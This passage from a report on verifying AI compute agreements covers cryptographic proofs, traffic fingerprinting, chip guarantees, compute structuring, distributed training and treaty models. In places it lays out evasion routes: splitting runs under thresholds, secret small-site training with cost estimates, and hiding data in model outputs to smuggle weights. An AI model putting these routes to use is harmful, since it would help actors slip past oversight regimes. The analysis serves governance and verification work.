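Re-running work can expose a false entry in the operator's log, but not a job the operator left out. Finding omitted jobs takes other evidence, such as the comparison of power use with declared work described earlier.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, it could show that the model with a given fingerprint gave a particular answer to a question, while keeping the model's parameters hidden.

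To make such a proof, the operator first publishes a commitment to the parameters, a short fingerprint that prevents it from swapping them later. It then writes the model's whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of these are long sums, because the model mostly multiplies grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. Checking a sum of 2^n terms directly would take 2^n steps, but a method called sumcheck takes n rounds, or about 30 for a billion terms. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the operator has to give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. An operator with a false total has almost no chance of passing every round. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the operator proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed beforehand.

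Checking a proof takes between a few thousandths of a second and a few seconds. Making one takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the software has to work through the model one layer at a time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the computing requirements that developers report. The systems differ in their security settings and hardware, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

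| System | What it proves | Time to make the proof | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A 13-billion-parameter model read 2,048 tokens correctly | Just under 15 minutes | One A100 |
| Attestable | The 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 wrote an answer | About 0.02 seconds per token | One H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself | One A100 |
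| VFT | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | Two to four |

Proofs of inference have become much faster to generate. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter per token. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second on an A100, and the newer FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths on an H100. At FlashProve's rate, proving inference for a model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token would take 0.0056 seconds per token, or about six seconds for 1,000 tokens. A hospital could wait that long for a proof, but proving a long training run step by step is still far too slow.

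*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a fact about the finished model. The developer commits to the parameters before the auditor chooses test questions, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. The proof shows what the model can do, but not which data the developer trained it on.

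Cryptographic proof systems exist as research prototypes and early products. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the chip maker. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals, four of which include cryptographic proofs of training. But a correct proof about one job doesn't show what else the cluster was doing.

### Recording all traffic in and out of a cluster

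A verifier could try to find out what else a cluster was doing by accounting for everything that leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data.

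Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random. The operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check it against the declared work without showing the verifier the data. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

An operator could try to hide messages in the technical fields of each data packet or in the gaps between packets, so the device would overwrite those fields with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers, so neither could hide a message in them. A splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see that the verifier received only hashes. With these measures, the design needs no processor that both sides must trust, but both must still trust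 that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because rounding makes exact repetition difficult, a cheating operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing the check. A cluster of 200,000 chips writing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

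Cankaya and colleagues argue that almost any useful output is too big to send through the slowest hidden channels. The army's vehicle search may be an exception. A hundred vehicle positions at 64 bits each come to 6,400 bits, which could be hidden in 64,000 tokens of ordinary answers. So the device would be better at stopping an operator from smuggling out a large model than a short list of targets.

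Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

### Rules built into the chip

The security processor, which Aarne and Petrie doubted could recognise malicious use, is part of a larger design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. The processor could sign statements about the work, such as that a training run stayed under a limit, without giving the exact figure. It could also block work that broke a set of rules, if the owner chose this or a government required it. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could permanently disable the chip.

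Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved chips. A state could then show that its civilian models were running only in known civilian data centres. This would keep a model off a drone's own computer, but an officer could still send requests to a civilian data centre over the internet.

Verifiers would have to trust the design and the factories. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring the supply chain and publishing the design for anyone to inspect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor and enclosure, partly so that different parties could make them.

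All of this is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip rule enforcement, and four more years to get it into wide use. It is also unclear how much a processor that inspects all the traffic would slow the chip.

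### A medical model for listed hospitals

Suppose a company rents eight machines with eight accelerators each and tells the provider that it serves only a medical model, and only to 40 listed hospitals. The provider has doubts, perhaps because one of the company's directors used to work for an arms maker. The company wants to prove both claims without showing anyone patient records.

The first thing to prove is which model ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype in which an auditor's tests run on a model inside protected hardware. The hardware signs the results for a public register, and users can then verify that they are talking to the model that passed. The medical company could run medical tests on its model this way, and each machine's report would show that the machine had loaded the tested model.

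The company could next run a published filter program that rejects requests unrelated to medicine, and attest to it as Jin and colleagues did. The provider would know that the filter checked every request, though not that it judged each one correctly.

To show who can read the answers, the company could write a gateway, a program that every answer must pass through. The gateway would hold a public encryption key for each hospital and encrypt each answer so that only the intended hospital could read it. If the list of keys were part of the measured program, adding a 41st recipient would change the hash.

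The hardest thing to prove is that the company ran only the model it reported. An attestation report covers one machine, and the company could run a second model on a machine that sends no report. But the provider knows from its billing records that the company rents eight machines, so it can require a report from each. It can also require reports throughout the rental, because one taken at start-up may reveal little about software loaded later. If the provider were under suspicion, an outside inspector would also need something like the proposed traffic device.

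| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The machines ran the medical model | Hash of the parameters in each report | Whether the model is also good at military tasks |
| A filter checked every request | Hash of the filter program | Requests that the filter misjudged |
| Answers went only to listed hospitals | Hash of the gateway and its list of keys | Who holds the hospitals' keys now |
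| The machines did nothing else | A report from every rented machine, throughout the rental | Flaws in the approved software; work on machines rented elsewhere |
| The hospitals used the answers for civilian care | None from the computation | Everything that happened after delivery |

The company could try to narrow the first gap by proving that the model scored low on a test of military skills. But a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, and Petrie and colleagues consider preventing this a very difficult open problem.

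No change to the machines would fill in the last row. A doctor at a listed hospital can copy an answer into an email to an army medical unit. A question about treating nerve-agent poisoning might come from a poison centre or from an army preparing to use the agent, and the model, the filter and the recipient could be the same in both cases. The list of hospitals also requires human judgement, because some hospitals treat both soldiers and civilians.

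Before any hardware can help, someone has to translate "civilian medical use" into conditions that a machine can check, such as this model, this filter and these 40 keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about treaties, where showing that a rule achieves its political aim requires a separate analysis from showing that everyone obeys it. Here, that analysis would include visiting the hospitals and asking whom they treat, and the provider would have to repeat it whenever the company wanted to add another hospital.

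## Splitting work between providers or moving it off the cloud

The company with the medical model could pass every check on its eight rented machines while renting a ninth from another provider. The first provider's records would be accurate but would not include the ninth machine. A customer can also use machines that no cloud provider owns. Neither method requires false readings or a disguised workload, so both work even if the provider makes no mistakes.

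### Splitting a job into pieces

In compute structuring, a customer splits one large job into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold. It resembles a banking crime, also called structuring. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so someone with $45,000 to hide may make five deposits of $9,000 at different branches.

One way to split a training run is to do the pieces in sequence. An account trains a model for a month and saves the parameters, and another account, perhaps with another provider, loads them and continues. Ten pieces of 10^25 operations add up to 10^26, and the result is much the same as from one unbroken run, so splitting adds little for the customer beyond extra administration. The other way is to run the pieces in parallel, with several accounts training copies of the model on different data and regularly combining what the copies have learned. This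 is less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the exchanges take time.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a two-step search for both. The first step flags a job as possible training if its total operations, its operations per second or the speed of the links between its machines is above a set limit. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each piece of a split job uses fewer operations than the whole job. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

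The second step adds up a customer's possible training jobs over every period of time. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange enough data. The customer is due for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed passes a limit R. Seferis and Fist would set R so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three years to train a leading model. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so for a run of 10^26 operations

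R = 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second

which is the top speed of about 1,100 H100s. Disguising the training as other work doesn't help, because a disguise can add operations but can't remove any.

Many honest customers would also exceed these limits, including any company that runs a popular chatbot on a few thousand chips. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect fewer than ten providers, and few customers, to work at this scale. Their argument weakens as the legal threshold falls and covers more customers.

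No provider can add up a customer's computing across several providers alone. Each would have to report the size, timing, data traffic and customer of its large jobs to the other providers or to a central body. Providers could replace customers' names with code numbers, as long as each customer has the same number everywhere. If the pieces of a job run in parallel, investigators would also need to know which accounts are communicating with each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking at data volumes and network addresses, but says this is likely to be difficult unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to join one scheme.

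The search also starts from a known customer. Two shell companies with no visible link would get separate totals, so the scheme depends on the identity checks described earlier. Because the first step ignores small jobs, a parallel run spread over many small clusters might never reach the second step. Seferis and Fist identify one case that would defeat their method, parallel training in which the pieces exchange almost no data, but they doubt that such training would work for the largest models.

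### Training over ordinary internet connections

Engineers have since made parallel training much easier. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes, which reduces the traffic between them. Compressing the changes reduces it further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate how far an evader could get with this method using sites too small to need registration under any proposed rule. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s and a 100-megabit internet connection. The run can last about two years, and the evader buys the hardware instead of renting it.

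The simulator discounts the work that the chips do in two ways:

C_quality = C × η × χ

C is the number of training operations the chips perform. The factor η, between 0 and 1, covers what the run loses by averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart and by compressing the traffic. The factor χ covers the loss from training too small a model, since each site usually has to fit the whole model into its own chips' memory. Multiplying the three gives C_quality, the size of an efficient run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model. In the simulated run that passes the EU's threshold of 10^25, the chips perform about 2.77 × 10^25 operations, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, so C_quality is 6.4 × 10^24.

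| Threshold passed | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the ban in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, the EU's presumption of systemic risk | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26, California's 2025 law on the largest models | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

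Rahman concludes that developers can use small unregistered sites to get around all of these thresholds. The last column weakens that conclusion for the two higher thresholds. A developer could get a model as good as the $3.8 billion one by training openly in one data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. Rahman considers the discount for small models too harsh when the mismatch between model size and data is moderate, but the $3.8 billion run trains its model on 51 times the efficient amount of data.

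The costs are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main discounts to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Parshall reran a modified version of the simulator with connections ten times as fast and found that 298 sites, rather than 4,706, could reach 10^26 operations. At Rahman's prices, the hardware for those sites would cost about $240 million.

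Real runs are still much smaller. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over the internet. It took 40 days and 330 volunteered machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and it was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. By the usual estimate for language models,

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the run took 6 × 8.6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations, about a four-hundredth of the EU threshold. It was also a public project with an open invitation, so it does not show that anyone could do the same in secret. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put internet training about 1,000 times behind the largest runs. It was growing about 20-fold a year against fivefold for the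 leaders, but Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up this decade.

Internet traffic would help investigators little. It is mostly encrypted, and each of the sites Rahman describes needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. Even a proven link between two sites would not prove evasion, because developers may split training for other reasons. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents training across several sites as a way for Europe to build leading models, because no single place there has enough power and chips.

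### Chips that no cooperating provider runs

An army can also buy its own chips. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Larger private clusters are easier for investigators to find. Satellites can usually pick out a site with the power of 10,000 H100s by its cooling towers or large chiller plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, which would be one of many on a military base.

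Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing power. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends mostly on a guess that investigators notice about a quarter of the trade, a rate taken partly from research on tax evasion and fraud. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls raise buyers' costs.

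Investigators have found some of this trade in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Inspections can fail, however. In December 2026, US prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman over a scheme that allegedly used fake servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of the businessman's companies makes parts for missile and radar systems. If that is right, the case is closer to military use than the university tenders described earlier, though the charges remain unproven.

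Customers can rent computing power from a provider under another government without smuggling chips. A Chinese cloud company probably holds the same billing records as an American one, but the Chinese government decides who abroad may see them. Its customers may have to use Chinese chips, which Epoch AI describes as workable but more expensive (*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Providers in third countries have offered better hardware. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. The deal was legal at the time. The US rule of November 2026 requires a license for deals of this size, but only for chips that US export law covers.

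A customer can also train a model in the cloud and use it somewhere else. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, and a model that recognises vehicles can be far smaller. The provider sees the training job and perhaps one download, as it would with a civilian customer. After that, the model may run on a classified network or on a drone's own computer. The army still pays for inference hardware, but no cloud provider has a record of how it is used. Of the technical proposals described earlier, only encryption that ties a model to approved chips would limit where it can run.

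### Jobs below every threshold

An army that starts from a downloadable model avoids most of the cost of training. Suppose it fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents, about 75 million words or several hundred long books. The formula above gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about three hours and twenty minutes. A model 50 times as large would need 2.4 × 10^20 operations, which is still only about 1/40,000 of the EU threshold.

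These estimates cover only computing. There is little reliable current evidence on the total cost of a military fine-tuning project, and preparing the data and testing the model may well cost more than the chips. As evidence, Seferis and Fist cite a 2023 experiment that cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, an early downloadable model, but it does not show how much it costs to make a model good at military work.

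Few proposals try to cover such jobs. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight treaty proposals, only MIRI's sets a numerical limit for fine-tuning. It would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 operations and monitor training from 10^22 operations upwards, about 2,000 times the size of the army's job. Another proposal would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little computing they take. That rule would apply to the army's job, but someone would have to find out about it first.

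Seferis and Fist acknowledge fine-tuning as a gap in their method but treat it mainly as a problem for future models, because today's are arguably safe. That argument is less reassuring for military uses, since Kimi K3 could already guide a simulated drone to a stationary target in Anthropic's tests.

### What a higher cost buys

Ansari reports Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling distributed computing everywhere. Defenders of compute rules answer that the rules are useful even without total control, because they make evasion expensive and slow. Seferis and Fist say it is infeasible to stop a determined actor from ever training a leading model. They would consider a delay of three years or more effectively safe, because by then the leading models will be more advanced and governments will have had time to react.

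But the delay also helps the evader. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, if a model needs 10^26 operations now, an equally capable one would need about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 27) after three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds to cover such models, and each reduction would also cover more honest customers.

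Higher costs can also make an evader easier to catch. MIRI's draft treaty now requires registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, as well as any with more computing power. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a secret 10^25 run by about 50%, though an earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), said the cost would nearly double. Rahman also estimates that the evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites need more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might report the operation.

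Whether the risk deters anyone depends on the stakes. In Parshall's model, a rational evader goes ahead only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A company that values a secret model at $100 million and faces a $300 million penalty would go ahead only if it thought its chance of being caught was below 25%. An army acting on its government's orders faces little penalty at home, so only near-certain discovery would deter it, unless other states could impose a penalty. Rahman likewise rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private evaders but not against states.

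The benefit is also smaller for smaller jobs. Parshall calculates that the memory limit would raise the number of 16-chip sites needed for a 10^26 run from about 130 to 298. Inspectors would then need 1,172 random visits a year, instead of the roughly 2,650 given earlier, for the same chance of finding one. For a 10^25 run, the number of sites would rise only from 13 to 15, and inspectors would still need more than 21,000 visits a year. The army's fine-tuning job needs one chip at one site and would still finish within a day if the rules made it five times slower.

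## Which AI agreements such evidence could support

An inspector has almost no chance of finding an army's fine-tuning job if it runs on a single chip, so a treaty banning such jobs would depend on the army's honesty. Many other possible agreements would not require inspectors to look for these jobs. How much a verifier must know depends on how the rule is worded, and a small change in wording can require the verifier to judge intentions instead of measuring something.

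### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What the verifier must know | Evidence that could supply it | Reliability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing used to train a model | Which clusters exist, which of them train models, and how many operations each run takes | Chip registers, satellite pictures and inspections; billing records, chip readings, power meters and repeated samples of the work | Good for large clusters with cooperative operators; unproven against a state that hides clusters or falsifies readings |
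| Ban on serving listed users | Who the customer is, who controls it, and who receives computing through it | Identity checks, company registers, government lists, access logs | Usable today; weak against shell companies and chains of resellers |
| Ban on all military use of certain computers | That every job on them is civilian and that nothing else ran | Lists of approved software, attestation, power and traffic monitoring, visits to the people who use the results | Mostly prototypes for the technical part; human judgement for the purpose |
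| Ban on one military use, such as AI in nuclear launch decisions | How a particular command system reaches a decision, and whether it would work the same way in a war | Inspection of the system, interviews, intelligence | No agreed method; cloud records hardly help |

A cap on training applies whatever the model is for. A cap on how much computing power each party may own would be simpler still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) points out that the verifier could then ignore what the chips do and look only for undeclared clusters. But this cap would also restrict hospitals and weather services.

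Bans on listed users are already in force, and the US rule of November 2026 is similar because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters. Even checks called "end-use" checks often depend on who the customer is. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), end-use verification of chip sales consists mainly of screening before the sale, when the exporter compares the buyer's declared use with its actual line of business. A seafood wholesaler that ordered 2,000 accelerators would fail this check, but the army's mapping company in Singapore would probably pass.

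How hard a ban on military use would be to verify depends on how it defines "military". Fujimoto and Benz count an AI system as military if a state's military institutions develop, operate or use it. Under that definition, verification would rely mostly on identity checks, and the ban would cover the army's payroll. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the data, such as weapons data, that developers may use to train large models. A machine could check compliance with that limit. They add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The army's vehicle search would not need weapons data either, because ordinary photographs of trucks would be enough.

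The computer used in nuclear launch decisions probably belongs to the armed forces and may be small. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US strategy for connecting sensors, AI analysis and commanders across the armed services, which also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications. An inspector would have to find out whether a model's output is one of many reports a commander considers or effectively determines the decision.

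Aarne and Petrie consider putting their proposed guarantee processors inside weapon systems so that, for example, a drone could prove that it requires a human decision. They call the idea speculative. Nobody knows how to write such a commitment as a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip once war breaks out. A ban on automated launch may still be worth having without inspections. A state that fears accidental nuclear war has its own reason to comply, but a state that stops training large models gives up an advantage and will want proof that its rivals have stopped too.

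### Asking whether anything undeclared ran

Baker and colleagues avoid sorting jobs by purpose. Operators declare their clusters and what they run on them, and the verifier checks that the declarations are true and complete. Suppose a state declares that a cluster of 1,000 chips runs only a weather model. The verifier then has four tasks:

- confirm that the weather model ran as declared;
- confirm that the model has the properties the agreement requires;
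- confirm that the cluster ran nothing else;
- confirm that the state has no hidden clusters.

Purpose comes up only in the second task, and the parties can settle much of it in advance by agreeing which programs are acceptable.

The study proposes six layers of evidence for these tasks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the layers fail independently and layer i has a chance p_ij of exposing a cheat at task j, the chance of detection at that task is

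d_j = 1 − (1 − p_1j) × (1 − p_2j) × … × (1 − p_6j)

Three layers with a 50% chance each would together catch 87.5% of cheats. But a rational cheat chooses the task where detection is least likely, so the chance for the whole system is the lowest of the four:

D = min(d_1, d_2, d_3, d_4)

If hidden clusters have only a 20% chance of discovery, better meters in the declared ones leave D at 20%.

According to Baker and colleagues, the technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until engineers make much more progress, while the human layers need little preparation. Staff can also report things that no meter measures. For example, an engineer may know that "item 14" in the supply plan means artillery shells. However, Baker and colleagues designed the system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose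 small deployments, which need few people. The human layers may also fail together, since an engineer too loyal to report a violation will probably lie about it in an interview.

#### Accounting in chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this accounting could enforce a limit on training. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

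unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − verified hours

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 are unexplained. At 40% of top speed, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the unexplained time could hold 4.3 × 10^23 operations. That is well below a cap of 10^25, although the same gap every month would reach the cap in about two years. The army's fine-tuning job takes about 3.3 chip-hours, so the gap could hide 90,000 such jobs. Accounting this accurate is therefore good enough for a cap on large training runs but nearly useless for a ban on military use.

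Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the links between groups of chips. Links within a group of, say, 128 chips would stay fast, but the connection to the outside would carry only enough data for the text that a model reads and writes. At one megabyte a second, sending one full update for a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than five hours. Ansari reports research suggesting that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the delay to a little over three minutes. The limit is therefore becoming a weaker barrier to training, and it never separated military from civilian inference.

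Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review still need years of research. They argue that physical access can often substitute for these methods, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras now. Such access requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

#### The clusters nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They consider the first task manageable because inspectors who remain unsure can have the site switched off. The second is also manageable for now, since one company makes nearly all advanced logic chips and another makes all the machines needed to print them.

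Hidden clusters are the weak point, because satellite pictures rarely reveal sites much smaller than 10,000 H100s, and even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 may escape detection if the owner tries to hide them. The 10,000 figure relies on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Cloud providers play a small part in the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only two include identity checks by cloud providers.

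### Proving that civilian computers stay civilian

Aarne and Petrie extend the accounting to civilian computing as a whole. If nearly all AI chips in data centres carried a guarantee processor, each user could prove a minimal claim about its work without revealing the work itself. A user could prove, for example, that it ran no AI, that its AI jobs were small, or that it trained no model on certain dangerous biological data. If such claims covered all civilian chips, rival states would have less reason to fear that civilian data centres were secretly doing the riskiest military work, and inspectors could concentrate on military sites.

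The scheme depends on a list of acceptable claims, and the work of maintaining that list grows with the number of programs and how often they change. A weather centre that runs 12 programs and updates each one monthly would need 144 approvals a year. A public cloud with 10,000 customers who each change their software weekly would need 520,000. Broader claims, such as "small AI jobs only", would need far fewer approvals but would also let through the army's vehicle search.

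Even the weather centre is not clearly civilian, since farmers and an air force may download the same forecast. The accounting can show that the centre ran nothing besides the forecast, which would be valuable if the parties feared a hidden weapons simulation, but it can't show who used the forecast.

Aarne and Petrie raise two further doubts. A state could pretend that some chips had gone missing and use them in secret, and the excuse would be plausible as long as chips sometimes really do go missing. The effort may also be unnecessary, because governments may trust their intelligence agencies to find the military sites that matter.

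### Two older regimes

#### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked civilian nuclear sites for decades. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, plant operators keep accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. The central quantity is material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

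If a plant starts with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 195 and ends with 402.8, then 2.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in making it. Measurement error matters more in a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

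The IAEA checks whether nuclear material has gone missing, and Baker and colleagues ask a similar question about computing. Their framework adapts the agency's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Completeness proved harder to verify for the IAEA too. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared material. A new protocol gave inspectors wider access from 1997, and they now also swab surfaces for stray particles.

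The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel.

#### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to a ban on military use. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical except those intended for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The same substance can therefore be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. For example, police may use tear gas for riot control, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

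Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check chemicals and their quantities rather than trying to judge intentions at every factory. The convention lists particular chemicals in three schedules, by their danger and civilian uses. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous, which include sarin. Thiodiglycol, which is used in ink but can be made into mustard gas in one step, is on the second schedule, and plants that handle more than a tonne a year must declare it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits sites, takes samples and checks whether the quantities match the declared business.

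The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but routine inspections cover only a few, and violations with the rest come to light mainly through their effects. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, because water treatment and industry use too much of it. The Syrian air force still violated the ban when it dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018, as investigators later established from samples, witnesses and the remains of cylinders.

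#### What computing shares with them

| What helped inspectors | Nuclear material | Chemicals | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Kilograms, which inspectors can weigh again later | Tonnes and samples | Chips; their working hours only if someone records them at the time |
| A minimum useful amount | About 8 kilograms of plutonium | Usually tonnes for battlefield use | Thousands of chips for a leading model; one chip for a vehicle search |
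| Few sources | Few plants enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Many factories, few of which handle the most dangerous chemicals | Few chip makers, but millions of chips with many owners |
| Items with almost no civilian use | Highly enriched uranium has few | Sarin and similar agents | No clear case; perhaps a model trained on weapons data |
| Traces of a violation | Particles on surfaces | Residue in soil and in victims | Few; a target chosen by a model can look like one chosen by an analyst |

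A cap on large training runs resembles nuclear safeguards because it concerns a countable resource, and a violation needs a lot of it. The comparison weakens over time, since better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. Plutonium in a sealed store also can't be in a warhead, but a chip can switch from forecasting the weather to picking targets within hours, and copies of a finished model can do both at once. Citing earlier work, Cankaya and colleagues call computing power much more dual-use than fissile material.

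A ban on military use of AI would be harder to make work than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because computing has no equivalent of sarin to put on a short list and a violation may leave no residue. States could still copy the convention's structure by banning military use in general and routinely checking for a few signs of it, such as known military models or training on classified weapons data. Most violations would then come to light through leaks or captured equipment, if at all.

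### Who would do the checking

Cloud providers would be poorly placed to judge whether their own governments were complying with an AI agreement. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a US defence department cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022, and Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between AI companies and arms makers such as Anduril and Lockheed Martin. A foreign state would have little reason to believe Microsoft's assurance that the American armed forces were complying, and the United States would have just as little reason to believe Alibaba's assurance about China's. A provider's own government could also order it to keep quiet, and a state that runs its own cloud has no independent provider.

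Cloud providers could play a more modest role, like that of a nuclear plant operator under safeguards. The operator keeps records, and inspectors take their own measurements rather than trust the operator or its government. A cloud provider could likewise record its clusters and jobs and hand over the records for checking. Baker and colleagues would use a duty to report violations to help establish blame. A provider or host government should notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it would suggest complicity. This inference is stronger for a secret training run on 10,000 chips than for the army's vehicle search, which an honest provider could easily miss.

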